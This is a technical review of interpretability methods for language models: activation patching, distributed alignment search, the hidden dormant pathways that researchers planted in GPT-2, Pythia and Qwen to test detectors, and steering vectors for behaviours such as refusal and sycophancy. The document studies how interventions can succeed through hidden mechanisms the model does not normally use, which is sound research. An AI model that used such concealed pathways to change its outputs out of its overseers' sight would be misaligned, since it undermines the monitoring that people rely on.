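Makelov and colleagues call h1 a disconnected direction because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h2 a dormant direction because it could affect the output but has the same value on every natural input. Patching either one alone therefore does nothing. Patching along the diagonal between them does change the output, because the difference in h1 sets the size of the edit and half of the edit's squared length goes into h2. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the network stores x along this diagonal.

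### The name task and fact editing

The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small when it completes the sentence about Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work found that it contributed little to the task.

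Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in the hidden activations of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about a causal variable, such as "the repeated name came first". The hypothesis predicts what the model should answer if that variable took its value from another prompt. With the model's weights fixed, an optimiser then adjusts a direction so that patching along it produces the predicted answers as often as possible.

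A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden dimensions to an output of 768 dimensions. Its null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, which are disconnected because changes along them don't affect the output. To test whether the effect of patching a direction depends on the null space, one can remove the part of the direction that lies in it and patch again.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
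|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100 per cent means the average preference for the right name has vanished, and a negative value means it has grown. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes this direction, did not shift the preference toward the wrong name.

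The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, although Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" differently there, as whatever the name movers do not use to compute their attention. They also found that only the heads known to produce the position signal wrote to this direction differently for the two name orders. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. So DAS can find a direction that the model uses, but patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, which needs a separate explanation.

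In another experiment, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real MLP did. So a direction like this doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. It may be enough that the layer lies between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream.

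Makelov and colleagues found a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. They also showed that any such patch corresponds to a small permanent edit of the layer's weights, like those made by the fact-editing method ROME. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use may be enough if the goal is to change the answer, but its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

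### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They point out that the test would also reject h3, the direction that really carries x in the small network. Raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h3 lies partly in the null space. Removing that part turns the direction (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this shorter vector into the patch formula moves the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3, so 20 per cent of the original effect remains.

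This figure holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that Makelov's code did rescale it, and that this would make the discrepancy larger. In this network, however, rescaling removes the discrepancy and the output becomes 3. The test still fails to separate the two cases, because the misleading diagonal produces exactly the same rescaled vector and also passes. This happens because the output is a single number, so only one direction remains after the null space is removed. The result for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions, is more informative.

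The more general argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Natural states of the small network all have the form (x, 0, x), and training doesn't force natural variation to be perpendicular to the next layer's null space. Directions that a model uses will therefore often have a disconnected part, so finding one is not by itself a sign of error.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a network may have more than one correct description. If we define s = h1 + h2 and d = h2 − h1, the output of the small network is s + d + h3. On a natural input x, these terms are x, −x and x, so the network computes x − x + x. If we patch the value of s from input 3 into a run on input 1, the output is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. This description only renames the network's parts, and in it s carries x just as much as h3 does.

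Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They grant that the MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two signals that cancel out, but argue that the same would probably have to be true of every MLP layer between two communicating components, which seems unlikely. The experiment with random weights strengthens their case, since the directions appear even where training could not have created cancelling signals. Cancellation is therefore a poor general explanation, though it remains possible in a particular layer.

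The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Wu and colleagues regard finding a direction that flips 4 per cent of answers as finding nothing, and note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component's share still matters when several components carry the same signal, because three components that each had this effect would together change the answer. That seems right for a circuit with several heads, but few researchers would have mistaken a direction that flips 4 per cent of answers for the model's main mechanism.

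The objection to the fact experiments is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may be overfitted, and its success supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the patched model returns the other prompt's answer. In the name task, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and obtained almost the same results. Intervening in the MLP flipped about 4 per cent of answers, and intervening in the residual stream flipped about 70 per cent. Their disagreement with Makelov and colleagues is therefore mostly about interpretation. Both groups accept that the MLP direction has an effect, but an intervention that produces the right answers cannot establish whether the model naturally uses that direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) supports this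 conclusion with a related construction, in which a rotation joins directions that have no causal connection in normal operation, so that patching them together imitates the hypothesised algorithm.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Even the correct patch in the small network, which changed h3, produced the state (1, 0, 3). Natural inputs never produce this state because they always give h1 and h3 equal values. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions create such off-distribution states and when this matters.

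Their simplest example is a set of natural states that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and well outside the circle. They prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem for every pair of points are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Activations in a real network are unlikely to form such a box.

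Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. For all three, the difference between edited and natural states was larger than the difference between two sets of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

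Some departures cannot affect the result. Let f be the computation that follows the edited layer. Grant and colleagues define its behavioural null space as all changes v for which

f(h + v) = f(h)

for every state h under consideration. In the small network, any change to h1 qualifies. The mismatch between h1 and h3 after the correct patch is therefore harmless to the claim that h3 carries x.

They call a departure pernicious if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway. One of their examples has four input numbers and three units that can each push a decision towards class A. The third unit computes

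max(0, a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

and is 0 on every natural input of either class. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the third unit 0.5 and leaves the other two at 0. The decision changes to A, as intended, but entirely through a unit that no natural class-A input activates. On their other class-B input, the same edit works through the first unit, which class A does use. A single steering direction can thus succeed by the normal route on one prompt and by a hidden one on another.

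A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of this example, the edited input still gives A in most contexts, but a context signal too weak to change the answer on natural inputs can now change it to a third class, C. Tests on a fixed set of prompts could easily miss this.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. An edit that later layers cancel does not matter to a claim about the final output, but it may matter a great deal to a claim about the layers in between. If the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control the model's behaviour, it does not matter which pathway the direction uses.

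To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a second term to the training objective of DAS:

total loss = behavioural loss + ε × distance from matching natural states

A patched state is supposed to represent particular values of the hypothesised variables. The method averages natural states that have those values, and penalises the patched state for differing from this average in position or angle. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a small synthetic task, applying the penalty only to the causal directions reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and helped directions trained on some classes work on others.

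A patch that is closer to natural states can still activate hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-unit network, the correct patch, (1, 0, 3), is 1.41 from the nearest natural state, while the misleading one, (2, 1, 1), is only 1.22 away, so a researcher who judged them by distance would trust the wrong one. The size of the edit isn't a reliable guide either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the whole difference between the source and the base, so it can activate a hidden pathway without leaving the scale of natural states.

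### Planting pathways in real models

Methods for detecting patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism are hard to test, because nobody knows which patches those are in an ordinary language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by building such mechanisms into GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. In one task, the model chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

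Each planted pathway begins with a unit that computes

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u · x above b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

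Researchers planted 24 units at a time in the model and varied how the units influenced it. Some acted on the output directly, some drove one existing neuron, and some drove 64 neurons. Each of these methods made at least one unit behave in a way it never does naturally. In the hardest version, the planted units drove 128 existing neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual.

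Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream. After each success, they switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the success was false. They then measured how well various scores separated false successes from genuine ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and both tasks.

| Score | Pathway visible in single units | Every neuron within its natural range |
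|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

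The first two distances did worse than chance on the pronoun task in every model, so false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the model's decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, was inconsistent. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score chatbots' answers during training, already uses this distance to flag suspicious patches.

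### Testing what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers, which they call hidden-pathway contribution. It needs only the model and a set of natural prompts:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of nearly all the values that each MLP neuron takes at the last word.
2. Carry out the intervention, and note the answer and its margin, the difference between the two answers' logits.
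3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into its recorded range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values from the one before.
4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the typical margin on natural prompts. Count any increase in the margin as zero.

Suppose the typical margin is 4 and a patch makes the model prefer "are" by 5. If the margin falls to 0.6 when the neurons are held in range, the score is (5 − 0.6)/4 = 1.1, and the patch depended heavily on unusual activity. If the margin falls only to 4.8, the score is 0.05. The same idea works in the three-unit network, where holding h2 at 0, its only natural value, changes the misleading patch's output from 3 back to 1 but does not affect the correct patch.

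This test measures whether the decision depends on the unusual activity, which a distance does not measure. It worked well when single units left their natural range. But for planted units that act directly on the output, the test is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off, so the versions that use existing neurons are better evidence.

The test was much weaker when every neuron stayed in range. Its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, though it was 0.94 for GPT-2 on the agreement task. Liu and Chen tried to detect unusual combinations of activations by first projecting each layer's activations onto a subspace fitted to 30 similar natural runs. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but for Qwen on the pronoun task it was still only 0.48, about chance.

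### Searches that find the planted pathways

DAS often used the planted pathways when they were available. On the pronoun task, pathways visible in single units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, that share ranged from under 1 per cent for one type of pathway in GPT-2 to 76 per cent for one type in Qwen. The optimiser is rewarded only for changing the answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

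Liu and Chen also tried to exclude the genuine signal by preventing DAS from using the main directions of natural variation or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, this restricted search still succeeded on roughly 8 to 26 per cent of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. Researchers using such a search to look for a second copy of a representation could mistake these successes for evidence of one.

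On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of the unrestricted search's successes that were dominated by hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes on that task still came almost entirely from pathways visible in single units. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted pathways powerful, so these percentages show what an optimiser does when strong shortcuts exist, not how common such shortcuts are.

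To look for natural cases, they applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. They also included the Mary and John task for these models.

| Intervention in unmodified models | Successes with a score above 1 |
|---|---|
| Patching the whole state at one word, all four models | 0.0% |
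| Other standard interventions, GPT-2 and both Pythia models | At most 0.8% |
| Restricted DAS, Pythia-6.9B, three tasks | 0 of 2,232 |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 49 of 154 (32%) |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Restricted DAS, Qwen2.5-7B, Mary and John | 0 of 206 |

The restricted searches in this table excluded the original DAS direction and only one main direction of variation. Excluding four main directions gave similar results for Qwen, with 30 per cent on the agreement task. The successes in Pythia probably came from a genuine signal spread across several directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that unexpected directions can reflect real structure.

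All the suspicious cases in Qwen came from patches at the last word, in layer 20. The patch had pushed neurons that are active on natural prompts outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody can switch off a natural pathway to check them, and because later layers may react to the clamping itself.

The low figures elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the test can miss false successes. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of them when single units were out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when single units stayed in range. The threshold can also miss weak pathways. If the typical margin is 4 and a patch wins by only 0.5, reducing the margin by 1 reverses the answer but gives a score of only 0.25. The test doesn't cover attention heads or neurons at other words, and for the two largest models it covered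 only about half of the later MLP layers.

The figures are also weak evidence about Makelov and colleagues' original example. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer, rather than the hidden activations of an MLP. In the original example, the patch makes the MLP output a position signal that it doesn't normally produce. The name movers may then respond to that signal as they do on any other prompt, in which case a search for unusual activity in later layers would find nothing.

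### Whole activations and trained subspaces

Dormant pathways seem to be a minor concern for ordinary patches between closely matched prompts. If researchers replace a component's whole activation with one from a natural run, a direction that is dormant in both runs stays unchanged at that point. The patched activation can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the prompt, but Liu and Chen found no sign that successful patches of this kind depended on out-of-range neurons. Redundant components and interactions are probably a greater source of error in these experiments. Dormant pathways remain a concern for zero ablation and large added vectors, since both can create off-distribution states.

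Trained subspaces deserve more suspicion, especially in the hidden layer of an MLP or after a researcher has excluded the obvious signal. A high success rate on new prompts rules out simple overfitting, but a pathway the model does not normally use can work just as reliably on those prompts. The flexibility of the search also matters. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a result that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. Limiting the search to linear subspaces avoids that extreme, but the diagonal in the three-unit network is linear and still misleading.

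Researchers can test whether a trained subspace predicts something they did not train it to predict. Makelov and colleagues checked which heads wrote to the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 and which heads read from it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* compares its subspace with random ones and tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of prompt. Researchers can also choose subspaces without optimising their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary almost independently, so that exchanging one is less likely to create an unnatural combination.

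Tracing which components write to a direction and which read from it gives the most direct evidence among these checks that the model normally uses that direction, because it can be done on ordinary runs. In the three-unit network, it would show that the input never changes h2 and that the output does not depend on h1. The diagonal therefore cannot be the route by which x normally reaches the output, unless one accepts the description in which two of the three signals cancel.

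## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

Copying the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream changed the answer more than copying the whole stream did. This is surprising because the direction is only part of the stream. Such results are common with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method used to find this direction, and they depend largely on what its training rewards.

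### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model with intermediate variables. In their smallest example, the algorithm copies two inputs, P and Q, into variables V1 and V2 and answers "true" if both are true. The network encodes true as 1 and false as 0, and computes

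h1 = 0.94 × P − 0.34 × Q

h2 = 0.34 × P + 0.94 × Q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

It answers "true" when the output is positive, which is correct for all four inputs.

To check whether h1 plays the role of V1, we can take a base input with P false and Q true, and a source input with both true. Copying V1 from source to base in the causal model changes the answer to "true". Copying h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". But h1 and h2 are P and Q rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is P, and copying it gives an output of 0.08, which means "true".

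DAS searches for such a rotation, R. The interchange formula is

patched state = R⁻¹ [ S × R(source) + (1 − S) × R(base) ]

where S is 1 for the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the others. With a single coordinate, this is the patch along one direction described earlier. For each pair of inputs, the causal model gives the answer that should follow from the swap, and training adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

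loss = −log P(the answer the causal model gives)

where P is the probability after the patch. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. For a causal model that computes whether each pair is equal, DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a search over groups of neurons. For a causal model that only stores the first object, DAS stayed near chance (0.5), so the score can distinguish algorithms.

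A subspace can score perfectly without representing the variable it was tested for. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "this word entails that one". A second rotation then split the subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words, so it stored the words rather than the relation between them.

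### Why a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) asked whether the extra effect of a learned direction comes from the network or from the training. They measured how far each patch moves the logit difference from the base input's answer towards the source input's answer. Their unit is the total effect T, the change from replacing the whole input.

Learned directions are compared with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same site from the source run. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can't introduce anything the source run didn't compute at that site. At the readout (the last layer's state at the last word), its effect is exactly T, because the output depends only on that state. At a single word in an earlier layer, the effect has to be measured.

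Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives its rate of change with each number in the state. A small change v to the state then changes the logit difference by about w · v. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the state by (d · Δ) d, so

effect of d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

The changes along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, which is the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

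Suppose w = (1, −1) and Δ = (2, 1).

| What we patch | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (2, 1) | 1 |
| First axis | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Second axis | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Direction of Δ | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Direction of w | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Halfway between w and Δ | (1.79, −0.29) | 2.08 |

The first axis has twice the effect of the whole state because it leaves out the second number, which reduces the effect by 1. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first axis isolates the concept better, since the direction in which the input actually moves the state has an effect of only 1. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ has the largest possible effect, but it lowers the second number, which the source input raises.

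For a single pair of inputs whose whole-state effect is positive, the largest effect is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ) × effect of the whole state

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The two coincide only when the angle is zero. The same formula holds for an average over many pairs if the output depends on the state in the same direction in all of them.

### Changing only the objective

Training with cross-entropy rewards these large effects. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the unpatched model gives the right one a logit advantage of 2 on the source input. The right answer then has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. A patch that raises the advantage to 4 lowers the loss to 0.02, although the unpatched model doesn't favour the answer that strongly on this input.

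Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. When they trained with cross-entropy, the direction's effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When they started from the same random directions but minimised the squared difference between each pair's effect and its natural total effect, the effects were typically within 3 per cent of T.

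In one task, the wording of a film review changes from "sweet" and "cherished" to "vile" and "hated", which should change the model's conclusion from "great" to "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction trained with cross-entropy moved the answer by 3.0 times the total effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

In tasks with only two answers, the angle between the average state change and the direction the output depends on predicted the largest possible effect to within about 2 to 6 per cent, before any training. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a predicted maximum of about 3.3 times T. With twenty names as possible answers, however, even the best single direction had a smaller effect than T in every model.

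Another possible explanation is that the source sentence differs from the base in a second respect that works against the intended answer. A direction that left out this second difference would then isolate the concept. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The median excess for each model was about the same as with the original sentences, in which the noun also changed, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun, the most obvious second difference, but they acknowledge that the test can't separate grammatical number from other properties of plural words.

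### Effects where the whole state has none

Inside the network, most sites carry only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in the six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T.

The second emotional word of the review ("cherished" or "hated") at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B is an extreme case. Copying the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. Holding all later attention weights at their base-run values reduced the direction's effect to 0.09 T, so the patch had apparently worked by making later words attend more to this word. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of DAS's excess but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole-state patching.

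At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The median change was small, at 0.04 T, but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T. A researcher who mapped only the learned effects could conclude that the network uses these sites for the task. These effects, like the planted pathways in Liu and Chen's models, show that a trained search can change the answer without using the model's normal route.

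The training target also matters. Squared error with T as the target still produced an excess inside the network, because it trained each site to produce the effect of the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the site, the method and the form of the loss but changed the target to the effect of whole-state patching at that site, the learned effect stayed close to that target. This is the best evidence that the excess comes largely from the objective.

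### Matching the natural output

Bao and colleagues (2026) also argue that maximising the probability of an answer encourages overfitting. Their method, CDAS, uses the same interchange as DAS but a different loss. As *Whose Effect Is It?* describes it, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary source run. This divergence is zero only when the distributions match, so the loss penalises a patch for making the right answer too probable as well as too improbable.

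At the readout, CDAS removed most of the excess in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests. Its median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T for each model, although single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. It was much less successful inside the network, where it had a significant positive effect at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had none. Cross-entropy had one at 4,300. Matching the source run's output prevents exaggerated answers, but it doesn't ensure that the patch works through the computation the model normally uses, because patching the whole state at most single sites doesn't reproduce that output.

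### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger contribution. The second measurement matters because some sites have an effect only in combination with another.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, with a confidence interval. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as extra evidence about the site.
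3. If the reference is not above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T. The last row comes from a different sentence about a doctor.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
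| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Comparing scores with whole-state patching changes how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks seven methods for locating linguistic features on 29 tasks. DAS ranks well ahead, but the median ratio of its score to that of whole-state patching is between two and three, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swaps two sets of word positions, which affects 19 tasks. After they fixed the error, DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks in each of the five models they re-ran.

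CausalGym had suggested that DAS benefits from being trained on the model's outputs, and it reported a second score that subtracts DAS's success on arbitrary labels. On that score, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. The benchmark's conclusions about where models process information may still hold. In one case that Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt, the path the original study described followed the sites where whole-state patching had its largest effects.

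When patching the whole state already gets every answer right, accuracy can't show that a direction has a larger effect, even one three times as large. A direction may also pass the check and still be wrong, because the check measures only the size of an effect. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, for example, the misleading diagonal has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. Conversely, their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state, but the evidence about which heads write to it and read from it still supports the claim that the model uses it.

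### When the map is too flexible

DAS restricts itself to rotations, but nothing in the underlying theory requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
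- In every layer, some state produces each possible output.
- The network has suitable neurons to assign to the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that a state contains everything about its input, so a flexible enough map can compute from it the value the algorithm's variable would have. The third means that the map can then turn any combination of swapped values into a state that gives the required answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

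The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't solve the task. On the equality task, non-linear maps reached more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. On the Mary and John task, they reached nearly 100 per cent in randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map matched it to the algorithm from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

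Linear maps can also give misleading results. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the accuracy of a random network above chance when its hidden layer was far larger than its input. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear transformation of just two dimensions to the usual rotation. This let them make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural in Pythia-1B, a rule that English doesn't have. The map connected a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated one that changes the verb.

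They found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Their map seemed to locate the variable for carrying a one, since swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the two dimensions the map had picked out lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 after removing random pairs of dimensions. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions. In further tests, they could also make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable would not do. Plain rotations didn't consistently produce either result, so the usual practice of restricting the map to rotations gives some protection.

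*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests another restriction, which is to take the hypothesised variables from established rules of grammar and sound. This would exclude silly hypotheses, such as gender controlling verb number, but a flexible map can match a sensible algorithm to a random network just as easily. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an old objection in philosophy that almost any physical system could count as running almost any program if the mapping was loose enough. They argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

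Sutter and colleagues also emphasise generalisation. Their maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. They compare the problem to the earlier debate about probes that learn a task themselves. Prediction scores for gene knockdowns raise a similar question about what a score would be without the supposed mechanism. The parallel is limited, because a prediction can't alter the laboratory measurement that researchers compare it with, while a trained intervention helps produce the output it is scored on.

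Testing on new names can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't remove inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on new sentence templates for the two-name version of the name task, and the effects of the directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases.

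## What a working steering vector shows about the model

Steering is simpler than DAS. Researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations, usually with the same strength on every prompt, to push its behaviour towards a property such as politeness or refusal. If the goal is only to control the model, it is enough that the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent. But calling the vector "the refusal direction" implies that the model also uses this direction to refuse when it isn't being steered. A working vector supports that claim only if the researcher can rule out other explanations of its effect.

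### Making and applying a vector

The steered activation is

h + αv

where h is the ordinary activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. A negative α pushes the behaviour the other way.

The most common way to obtain v is to take a difference of means. Researchers collect pairs of examples that differ in the property, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question, record the activations for both, and average the differences. This works best when the differences point in similar directions. Differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), but (3, 1) and (−3, 1) average to only (0, 1) because the larger components cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that such cancellation explains why some datasets give much shorter vectors than others, even though the differences within single pairs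 are about equally long. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how clearly positive and negative examples were separated and how well steering worked.

Researchers can also take v from the weights of a probe that detects the property or from a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, or they can train v so that the steered model gives the desired responses. Trained vectors often steer better, but, as with DAS, the training rewards any vector that produces the right output, regardless of how it does so.

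A steering vector's effect depends heavily on its layer and strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering changed multiple-choice answers most when applied 35 to 52 per cent of the way through three of the models, but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5.

Stronger steering also tends to damage other abilities. Raj therefore chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 vectors passed when tested on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, but average accuracy on school maths problems, which the limit did not cover, fell by 10 points.

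Success also depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. A language model scored the steered models' free-text answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
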